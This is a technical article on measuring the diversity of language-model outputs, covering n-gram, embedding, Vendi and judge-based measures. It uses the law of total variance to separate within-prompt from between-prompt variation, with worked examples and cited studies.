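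In the example, the vectors could be A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 1, 0) and D = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.49, 0.07, 0.4, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.445, so the total variance is 0.555. This is lower than 0.74 because it in effect includes each answer's distance from itself, which is zero. Multiplying by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, corrects this to 0.74, which estimates the variance of the model's outputs rather than of these four answers alone.

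The same formula works for categories. Code each method as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere (a one-hot vector). The average vector then lists the probabilities of the methods, and

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the chance that two independent answers use different methods. With shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 it is 0.625.

This kind of variance becomes insensitive as variety grows. A model that gives ten equally common, unrelated kinds of answer scores 0.90, and one that gives twenty scores 0.95.

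### The effective number of different responses

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, set out to fix this with an idea from ecology, where the diversity of a habitat is its effective number of species. They put the similarities between all n items in a matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and find the eigenvalues λ of K/n. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is its exponential:

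$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all items are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to n, when no two items have anything in common and every eigenvalue is 1/n. In the example, A and B contribute the eigenvalues (1 + 0.96)/4 = 0.49 and (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and C and D contribute 0.40 and 0.10. The score is 2.70, so the four answers are about as diverse as 2.7 completely unrelated ones.

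Averaging the distances between outputs can hide repetition that the Vendi score's eigenvalues reveal. Friedman and Dieng compared models that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one of them, a hidden Markov model, among the most diverse, but the Vendi score ranked it last. Its molecules were mostly unlike each other, but they included clusters of exact or near duplicates.

Vendi scores come in different orders, which weight common and rare items differently. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends low orders (0.1 to 0.5) for measuring diversity, because they respond more to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order-2 score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and that this sum is the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each item with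 itself. For the four embeddings, the order-2 score is 2.44. With categories, every similarity is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing, and the order-2 score is exactly 1/(1 − tr Σ), where tr Σ is the total variance. For the three methods, this is 1/(1 − 0.625), or 2.67.

The similarities can come from embeddings of the text, from n-gram overlap or, in a variant called G-Vendi, from the gradients that each example produces in a model. Jalali and colleagues add Conditional-Vendi, which is meant to remove the variation that comes from the prompts.

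### Counting methods with a judge

The most direct way to measure strategic diversity is to have a person, a classifier or a language model sort the responses by approach and then count the approaches. A good judge would find three methods in the example, but a judge that grouped C and D together would find two, since both split a product into parts. The count depends on how finely the judge divides the methods, and there is often no right answer.

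A model judge's choice can also depend on the order in which it sees the options. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random. When it scored each set separately instead, its preferences agreed with human annotators' preferences 80.6% of the time. The five annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

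*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) likewise found that people agree less about genre, tone and style than about quality. On genre, tone and style, its judge agreed with the combined human verdict slightly more often than individual people agreed with each other. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) had a language model score creative writing for quality, diversity and novelty, and found the diversity scores the least reliable. Some disagreement is therefore inherent in the question, so a better judge won't remove it.

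### One redundant answer, eight scores

Removing B from the example shows what each measure rewards. B is a paraphrase, so removing it loses no method:

| Measure | All four answers | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 − self-BLEU (words and pairs) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Entropy per word | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Embedding variance of the set | 0.56 | 0.53 |
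| Vendi score | 2.70 | 2.64 |
| Number of methods | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that two independent answers differ in method | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Both wording measures fall. Entropy also falls, assuming the model is now equally likely to write any of the other three answers. Mean cosine distance rises because the closest pair is no longer in the set. The embedding variance of the set falls slightly, but only because it is calculated without the n/(n − 1) correction, which is larger for three answers than for four.

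The measures disagree much more on outputs from real models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3. On story writing, a length-adjusted form of distinct-n rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think version, which has had further training on reasoning. Mean cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6. Training appeared to more than triple diversity by the first measure but to cut it by more than half by the other two.

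Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Vendi score doesn't independently confirm the cosine distance result, because they computed both from the same embeddings. They also ran a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. By that measure, the Think version's stories still contradicted each other more than they agreed, so some differences in content remained.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested the measures on sentences whose diversity they could control. GPT-4-turbo wrote sets of four sentences that each had to use the same few words. The researchers then made some sets less diverse by adding paraphrases, and corrupted others. All scores in this table are arranged so that higher means more diverse:

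| Measure | Ordinary set | Two sentences replaced by paraphrases of a third | Nonsensical sentences | Words in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU (up to 3-grams), % | 79.5 | 63.3 | 81.0 | 96.8 |
| Distinct-4, % | 93.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 99.9 |
| Mean cosine distance, % | 26.8 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 2.01 | 1.55 | 2.63 | 2.04 |

Every measure responded to the paraphrases, though distinct-4 barely changed. Shuffling the words pushed the wording scores close to their maximum but hardly affected the embedding scores. Nonsense raised the embedding scores far more than the wording scores.

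The researchers also checked how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. Self-BLEU agreed about half the time, no better than chance, while the embedding measures agreed 72% to 81% of the time. Most of self-BLEU's failures came from the corrupted sets, and on sensible sentences it agreed 67% to 74% of the time. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, so part of the embedding measures' advantage comes from the test's definition of diversity. The gap may be smaller for filtered data, in which every response is correct.

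### The same entropy can mean different things

Token entropy takes little computation to record during sampling, so it would be a convenient substitute for semantic diversity if it tracked it closely. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) tested how closely it does in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They used the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The developers had fine-tuned the instruct versions to follow instructions. For each of four tasks (mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing), they drew 100 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts, sampling at temperature 1 from the 100 most probable tokens. They then had an average entropy per token and a mean pairwise cosine distance D for each of the 2,400 combinations of model, task and prompt.

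They then fitted a regression for D:

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D}=0.688\,R+F\,(-0.325+1.323\,R)+\text{other terms}$$

R is the entropy rate, in standard deviations from its mean. F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The other terms are a constant and adjustments for response length, task, prompt and model family. The logarithm on the left side of the equation keeps predictions of D between 0 and 1.

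The slope on entropy is 0.688 for base models and 0.688 + 1.323 = 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, nearly three times as steep. Putting the coefficients into the formula for sentence completion, with the length terms at zero, gives these predictions:

| Entropy rate | Predicted cosine distance, base | Predicted cosine distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 0.17 | 0.04 |
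| At the mean | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning lowered the entropy rate for every model and task, and nearly all the fine-tuned averages fall below the overall mean, so fine-tuned models rarely reach the bottom row. In the range below the mean, a fine-tuned model's responses are more alike than those of a base model with the same entropy. This is likely because more of the remaining choices are between wordings, such as "9" and "nine", than between answers, such as "9" and "50". Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models turn uncertainty into semantic diversity more efficiently, but that describes the slope, which is how fast diversity rises with entropy.

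The steeper slope remained steeper under other measures of diversity, but the ratio between the two slopes varied widely. It was 4.6 with a different embedding model, 2.8 with the Vendi score, and 1.7 when a language model grouped the responses by meaning. The study is descriptive, and its fine-tuned models were not produced by self-training. It does show that equal token entropy is not evidence of equal variety in meaning, at least when the models have had different training.

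### What else moves the score

The result can depend heavily on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool for these measurements, compared about 800 human essays with about 800 essays by language models on the same topics. With embeddings of meaning, the mean pairwise distances were almost identical, at 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. With embeddings of writing style, they were 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models' essays.

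Even two embedding models meant to capture meaning can give opposite results. At equal entropy and length, the mathematics answers in Cheng and colleagues' study scored as more varied than the sentence completions with one embedding model (a coefficient of +0.180) and less varied with another (−0.181). Comparing scores across tasks is therefore risky, and any important comparison should be checked with a second embedding model.

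Response length affects almost every measure. Longer texts reuse common words, so distinct-n falls even if the content is just as varied. The length-adjusted form that Karouzos and colleagues used divides the number U of different n-grams by the number expected if T n-grams came at random from a vocabulary of size V:

$$\frac{U}{V\big(1-(1-1/V)^{T}\big)}$$

Real words aren't equally common, so this corrects only part of the problem. Embeddings can blur differences in detail because a long response has to fit into a vector of the same size as a short one.

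For entropy, the total and the rate per token can move in opposite directions. When Cheng and colleagues measured Gemma-3-12B on story writing, fine-tuning cut the effective number of choices per token from 8.7 to 2.2, yet the total entropy of a story rose by 29% because the stories got longer. (Counting the 5,000 most probable tokens instead of 100 shrank the rise to 4%, which is within the margin of error.)

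The number of responses also affects some scores. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of items, so a score of 3 is high for 4 responses and low for 100. Including every answer in the example twice would leave the Vendi score at 2.70 but halve distinct-1 to 0.38. Mean pairwise distance over different responses has the same expected value for any number of independent samples above one, but it is very noisy with only a few. A fair comparison of two data sets requires drawing the same number of responses per prompt from each.

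A diversity score also depends as much on the sampling settings as on the model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version of Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the comparison fair but is well below the 1.0 that the developers recommend for the base model. In *One Model, Many Modes*, lowering the temperature of ordinary sampling quickly reduced n-gram diversity, while raising it added little embedding diversity. Changing the temperature can therefore appear to change diversity a lot when it has mostly changed the wording.

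Finally, broken text often scores as diverse. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise gets a high Vendi score, as well as high average dissimilarity and many distinct n-grams. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Qwen3-1.7B had to list several answers along with their probabilities, a technique called verbalized sampling. On one creative writing data set, the results averaged 1.13 for quality on a scale that starts at 1, but their embedding diversity was higher than that of ordinary samples. The judge rated the two about equally diverse (1.52 and 1.53).

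In simple self-distillation, a diversity score would count unusable samples as variety too. Measuring the correct responses separately avoids this. When Karouzos and colleagues did this for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the apparent loss of diversity remained, compared with 83% for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

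## How does the law of total variance separate diversity within a prompt from diversity between prompts?

A diversity score for a whole data set combines variation within prompts, because the model answers the same prompt in several ways, with variation between prompts, because different prompts require different answers. A model with one fixed answer to each prompt would still produce a varied data set if the prompts were varied enough. The law of total variance separates the two contributions exactly.

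### The law and its proof

Pick a prompt X at random and sample a response to it. Let Y be any number that describes the response, such as its length, its reward or one coordinate of its embedding. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the within-prompt variance (V_w), the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the between-prompt variance (V_b), which measures how much the average response changes from prompt to prompt.

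To prove it, write m(X) for the average response E[Y|X]. For any single prompt, the average of Y² is Var(Y|X) + m(X)². Averaging this over prompts and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[m(X)^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}[m(X)]\big)^2$$

and the last two terms are the variance of m(X). The only requirement is that the variance of Y is finite.

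Suppose a data set has four responses, with values 1, 3, 5 and 7. The mean is 4, the squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. Two prompts produced two responses each, and there are three ways to pair them up:

| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt means | V_w | V_b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 2 and 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 7 | 3, 5 | 4 and 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

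In the top row, the model answers each prompt in nearly the same way, and most of the variance comes from differences between prompts. In the middle row, most of the variance comes from differences among answers to the same prompt. The total is 5 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. V_w is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show whether some prompts get more varied answers than others. In the bottom row, V_w is 5 because the variance is 9 for one prompt and 1 for the other.

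### From single numbers to embeddings

An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and the law holds for each of them. Adding up the coordinates gives the same law for the trace of the covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_X\big]}_{V_w}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|\mu_X-\mu\|^2}_{V_b}$$

Here μ_X and Σ_X are the mean and covariance of the responses to prompt X, and μ is the mean over everything.

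The total variance of embeddings of length 1 equals their mean cosine distance, so V_w is the mean cosine distance between two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting V_w from the total variance gives V_b, which equals the average cosine similarity of two responses to the same prompt minus that of two responses whose prompts are drawn independently.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts and a mean of about 0.8 between one model's responses to the same prompt. These figures give a V_w of 0.20, a total variance of 0.89 and a V_b of 0.69. The estimate is rough because one figure is a median and the two come from different sets of prompts, but it suggests that in a pool of answers to unrelated questions, over three quarters of the embedding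 variance can come from the questions.

### Estimating the two parts

Take N prompts, sample K independent responses to each, and let ȳ_i be the average response to prompt i and ȳ the average of these averages. The estimates are

$$\hat V_w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|y_{ij}-\bar y_i\|^2$$

$$\hat V_b=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\bar y_i-\bar y\|^2-\frac{\hat V_w}{K}$$

The subtraction in the second line corrects for noise in the prompt means. The average of K random responses differs from the prompt's true mean by a random error with variance V_w/K. The observed means would therefore vary even if the true means were all the same, and without the correction this noise would count as between-prompt variance.

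The bias is large when K is small. Suppose the true values are V_w = 0.20 and V_b = 0.05. Applying the law directly to a large pool of sampled responses, with no corrections, would on average give:

| Responses per prompt (K) | Apparent V_w | Apparent V_b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Going from 2 responses per prompt to 16 nearly doubles the apparent within-prompt variance, even though the same model wrote all the responses. Data sets with different K can therefore be compared only after both estimates have been corrected.

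With few samples, the corrected estimate of V_b can be negative. If the pairs (1, 5) and (3, 7) are random samples, the estimate of V_w is 8, the variance of the two means is 2, and V_b comes out as 2 − 8/2 = −2. This means that the prompt means are closer together than sampling noise alone would usually make them, so there is no evidence of a difference between the prompts. (The values 4 and 1 in the earlier table describe those four numbers, whereas these estimates describe the distribution they came from.)

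With K = 1 the formula for V_w divides by zero, and no other formula can separate V_w from V_b, because the data determine only their sum. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Brittlebench*, where they reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning. They divided the variance in correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording, and the wording part was up to half of a model's total. But they ran each version only once, so some of the changes from right to wrong may have come from random sampling. They therefore treat the wording part as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

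When a training set has one response per prompt, like Zhang and colleagues' self-distillation data, researchers can estimate the diversity within prompts by sampling a few extra responses to some of the prompts, using the same model and settings. This takes little extra compute, and the extra responses are used only for measurement.

RFT filtering often keeps many responses to easy prompts and few to hard ones, and some recipes also remove near-duplicates. The law still holds exactly for the filtered pool if each prompt is weighted by its number of responses. But the V_w/K correction assumes independent samples, and removing near-duplicates makes the remaining responses dependent on each other. The diversity of the model's correct answers is therefore better estimated after checking correctness but before removing duplicates.

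### The choice of prompts sets V_b

V_b depends on the choice of prompts at least as much as on the model. Ten unrelated questions give a much larger V_b than ten paraphrases of one question. V_w also depends on the prompts, since a request for a story allows more varied responses than a multiplication problem. A comparison between two models therefore has to use the same prompts for both.

The split also depends on what counts as one prompt. Merging ten paraphrases into one group moves the differences between them from V_b to V_w. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested models that judged whether examples were unsafe, using 15 prompts per example in three families of five. Differences within families made up 87% of the variance in the models' scores for the same example, and differences between family averages made up 13%. Treating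 each prompt as its own group would have put all of this variance between prompts.

### Pass/fail rewards

For a reward R that is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward on a prompt is the success rate P, and the variance is P(1−P). The law becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(P)$$

All four of these prompt collections have an overall accuracy of 50%:

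| Success rates of the prompts | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.25, half 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total variance depends only on overall accuracy, so it adds nothing to the pass rate. The within-prompt part limits the gradient for each prompt, and therefore what the model can learn from filtering. When every prompt has a success rate of 0.5, the filter removes half of the responses to each prompt and shifts the model towards the half it keeps. When half the prompts have a success rate of 0 and half have 1, the filter also removes half of the data, but it never favours one response over another to the same prompt, so apart from sampling noise, the model learns nothing from the filtering.

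The within-prompt part can also be read off from two pass@k scores. The chance that at least one of two responses is correct is 2P − P², and subtracting P leaves P − P². Averaged over prompts,

$$\text{pass@2}-\text{pass@1}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big]$$

In the table, pass@1 is 0.5 throughout, while pass@2 falls from 0.75 in the top row to 0.5 in the bottom row.

Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) proves that under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. Any such guarantee has to assume that some change in the parameters would favour the better responses, which reward variance alone doesn't ensure. The scale of graded rewards also matters, because multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², as Razin and colleagues note. V_w and V_b change by the same factor, so their shares of the total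 are safer to compare than their sizes.

The same split is useful for judging whether fine-tuning worked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a benchmark score into a part from sampling different answers and a part from the choice of questions. Pairing the results of two models on the same questions cancels much of the difference in difficulty. In these paired comparisons on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling answers, so averaging over several answers per question greatly reduces the noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points with single answers and no pairing, but 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. The split also applies to training loss. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) shows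 that extra responses per prompt leave part of the variance in the loss unchanged.

### A third level: prompt, approach and wording

V_w counts a change of wording and a change of method alike. If S is the approach that a response takes, applying the law a second time, inside each prompt, separates them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,S)\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,S]\mid X)\big]}_{\text{approach}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])}_{\text{prompt}}$$

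Here is a small data set with two prompts, two approaches to each and two wordings of each approach:

| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 8 |
| Prompt 2 | 10, 12 | 16, 18 |

The total variance is 35, of which wording contributes 1, the choice of approach 9, and the prompts 25. Without labels for the approaches, we can measure only the combined variance within prompts, V_w = 10. A model that always used the same approach but had a wording variance of 10 would have the same V_w.

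To make this split, a person or model has to label the approaches, and a judge that draws finer distinctions will attribute more of the variance to approach. In small samples, each approach may appear only once per prompt, which makes approach and wording as hard to separate as prompts and responses are when K = 1.

Rewards can have a third level too. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a response passes only if its format is valid and its answer is correct. If these are independent, with probabilities p_f and p_c, then the variance of the reward on one prompt is

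$$p_f p_c(1-p_c)+p_c^2\,p_f(1-p_f)$$

The first term comes from right and wrong answers among validly formatted responses, and the second from whether the format is valid. Suppose half the responses are validly formatted, and 90% of those have the right answer. The reward variance is 0.2475, close to its maximum of 0.25, but only 18% of it comes from correctness, so training on this prompt would mostly teach formatting.

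For embeddings, the meaning of a given V_w depends on the level of approach. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argued that language models converge on the same few ideas. In its best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper also treated cosines above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having a language model label the ideas. Of 750 metaphors about time by 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers, and there was a long tail of rarer comparisons. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some responses offered several metaphors. The original paper's data had the same pattern, with a river in 90.2% of responses.

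They then measured the similarity between responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt. The median cosine was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. If that is typical, even a model that never repeated an idea would have a V_w of only about 0.3, so a measured value of 0.2 is less extreme than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained. Neither study had a human baseline, so it is unclear how much of this convergence is specific to language models.

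### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

Ecologists have long made the same distinction, calling the average diversity within a site alpha, the diversity between sites beta, and the diversity of the whole region gamma. Schaeffer and colleagues explain it with two forests that contain the same 50 species in equal numbers. In the first, every plot contains all 50 species, while in the second, each plot contains a single species that varies from plot to plot. Both forests have the same gamma diversity, but the second has lower alpha diversity and higher beta diversity.

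For categories such as species or solution methods, the chance that two independent draws differ is 1 − Σp², which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index. This index is a total variance, so the law splits it exactly into alpha and beta. Both forests have a gamma of 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. In the mixed forest, alpha is 0.98 and beta is 0, and in the other the values are reversed.

Language models can behave like the second forest. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, computed the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 passages from books, at a temperature of 0.1. Two draws of the next token for the same passage differed 10% of the time on average, while two draws from the pool of all 200 passages differed 98% of the time. The difference of 88 percentage points is variation between contexts. At this setting the model is nearly deterministic, but a diversity score computed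 on its pooled output would be close to the maximum.

The groups can also be models. In the metaphor study of Schaeffer and colleagues, 15 models each answered the same prompt 50 times. Averaged over 12 topics, the pooled variance was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150 between them. Here too, a higher total doesn't always mean more variance within groups. Metaphors about nature had a higher pooled variance than metaphors about love (0.400 vs. 0.378) because the models differed more from each other on nature, even though individual models varied less (0.207 vs. 0.226).

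Alpha and beta add up to gamma for variance, but not for every diversity measure. Effective rank, which estimates how many directions in embedding space the responses use, was 17.4 within models, 6.5 between the models' averages and 43.7 for the pool. In some of the study's plots, each model's average embedding is rescaled to length 1 before the spread between models is measured. This raises beta from 0.150 to 0.184, so alpha and beta no longer add up to gamma even for variance.

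### Entropy and Conditional-Vendi

Entropy has a decomposition of the same form:

$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid X)+I(X;Y)$$

The entropy of the response, H(Y), is the sum of the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known, and the mutual information I(X;Y), which is the part that the prompt explains. (Jalali and colleagues write X for the response and T for the prompt, so their equation is H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T).) Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product of effective numbers. The 50 species are then 50 × 1 in the mixed forest and 1 × 50 in the other.

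Jalali and colleagues extend this to the Vendi score, so that it accounts for similarity as well as exact matches. They make one matrix of similarities between prompts and another of similarities between responses, and multiply the two entry by entry. In the resulting joint matrix, two items are similar only if both their prompts and their responses are. Conditional-Vendi is the exponential of the entropy of the joint matrix minus the entropy of the prompt matrix, and it obeys the product rule

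$$\text{Vendi}=\text{Conditional-Vendi}\times\text{Information-Vendi}$$

where the last factor measures how strongly responses depend on prompts. The order-2 version, Conditional-RKE, has a simple formula. If t_ij is the similarity of prompts i and j, and s_ij the similarity of their responses, then

$$\text{Conditional-RKE}=\frac{\sum_{ij}t_{ij}^2}{\sum_{ij}t_{ij}^2\,s_{ij}^2}$$

This is 1 divided by the average squared similarity between responses, with more weight on pairs whose prompts are alike. Take two unrelated prompts and two unrelated answers, a and b:

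| Responses to prompt 1 | Responses to prompt 2 | RKE | Conditional-RKE | Information-RKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a, a | b, b | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In a test with images, Jalali and colleagues had Stable Diffusion XL draw up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts specified only "an animal", both the Vendi score and Conditional-Vendi rose with the number of kinds. When the prompts specified the kind of animal, the Vendi score rose just as before, but Conditional-Vendi rose only slightly. In a test with text, Llama 2 wrote 20,000 short stories at each of several temperatures, and Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3.

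These scores have the advantage of not needing several responses to the same prompt, because they compare responses to similar prompts instead. They assume that differences between those responses come from the model. But if all the prompts are completely unrelated and each has one response, every t_ij between different items is 0, and Conditional-RKE is 1 no matter how the model behaves. If the prompts are related but differ in ways that affect the responses, the score counts the resulting differences as the model's own diversity.

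The scores also need a lot of data. The error bound for Conditional-Vendi depends on the product of the two embedding dimensions, which is about 260,000 for two 512-dimensional embeddings. Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples. In tests on images and captions, Conditional-Vendi had not converged at 25,000 samples, the practical limit. Conditional-RKE and a truncated version of Conditional-Vendi that keeps the 10,000 largest eigenvalues both converged before 15,000. In most experiments with self-generated data, it is easier to sample eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts and estimate V_w directly.

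For ordinary text, though, there is usually only one human continuation of any given passage. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, therefore used Conditional-Vendi to compare models with the text they had learned from. They took 20,000 short passages from the training data of three open models and had each model continue the opening tokens. These are the scores for the original continuations and for the models' own:

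| Model | Training data | Temperature 1, no truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

The last column shows why the absolute values need careful interpretation. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same continuation every time, so its within-prompt diversity is zero and its effective number of continuations per prompt is 1. Yet OLMo's score is 218.9, entirely because the prompt similarities treat different openings as partly the same. Wu and Farnia point out that the matrix version of conditional entropy, unlike the ordinary version, is not an average of the entropies for individual prompts.

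Comparisons within a row are more informative because the openings are the same. Training data scored highest in every row, and the gap persisted with longer passages and with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The gap often shrank when the model had more text to continue. With 32 tokens of context and 16 to write, OLMo scored 516.0 without truncation, against 524.0 for the training data. A model's own samples may therefore be somewhat less varied than the text it learned from, even before truncation or filtering.

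### How large are the shares in practice?

The most direct measurement of the shares comes from Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. They also counted the ideas in each response, a measure called fluency. A statistical model then divided the variance into four parts:

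| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt and model combined | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The third row is the interaction, meaning that some prompts work better with some models than with others. (The fluency figure in that row is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.)

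Self-training uses only one model, so differences between models drop out. For a fixed model, the between-prompt variance is the sum of the prompt and interaction parts, and the within-prompt variance is the variance from repeated sampling. On average over these models, prompts account for 82% of a model's variance in originality but only 31% of its variance in fluency. Both figures come from the same responses to the same prompts, so the split depends heavily on which property one measures.

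All ten prompts are versions of one task, and a set of unrelated tasks would probably have a larger between-prompt share of the variance. Averaging the originality score over the roughly 48 ideas in a response also removes much of the randomness in individual ideas, so the variance from repeated sampling would be larger for single ideas.

Haase and colleagues left each model at its provider's default settings, so differences in temperature count towards the model share, and collecting more samples would not remove their effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeated runs reduces the error from each of them, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature, only becomes visible when someone tries other values.

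Which share of the variance is useful depends on what one plans to change. Filtering fine-tuning data relies on differences among responses to the same prompt. Searching for a better system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each question) requires the average reward to differ between system prompts. *p1* (2026) estimates the variance between system prompts by subtracting the response variance from the total. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, system prompts contributed more variance than sampling, while on the AIME mathematics competition nearly all the variance came from sampling. When the researchers optimized the system prompt separately for each of ten AIME questions, the reward rose most on the questions where average reward varied most between system prompts.

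## Should a data budget go to more prompts or to more answers per prompt?

A fixed budget can buy many prompts with one response each, or fewer prompts with several responses each. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues apply the law of total variance to the training loss and derive a formula for the best number of responses per prompt, which depends on how much the responses vary and how much more a prompt costs than a response. The algebra is sound, but the experiments mostly measure held-out loss, and the few results on task performance are much less encouraging.

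### What extra answers can reduce

The loss on a training set is an estimate of the average loss over all the prompts and responses that the researchers might have collected. In this section V_w and V_b are variances of that loss, not of embeddings. For a randomly chosen prompt, the average loss over K independent responses has variance V_b + V_w/K. Averaging over N independent prompts divides this by N:

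$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat L)=\frac{V_b}{N}+\frac{V_w}{NK}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second. Suppose V_b and V_w are both 1. With 100 prompts and one response per prompt, the variance is 0.020. Four responses per prompt lower it to 0.0125, and adding more responses to the same prompts can't bring it below 0.010. With 200 prompts and one response per prompt, the variance is 0.010.

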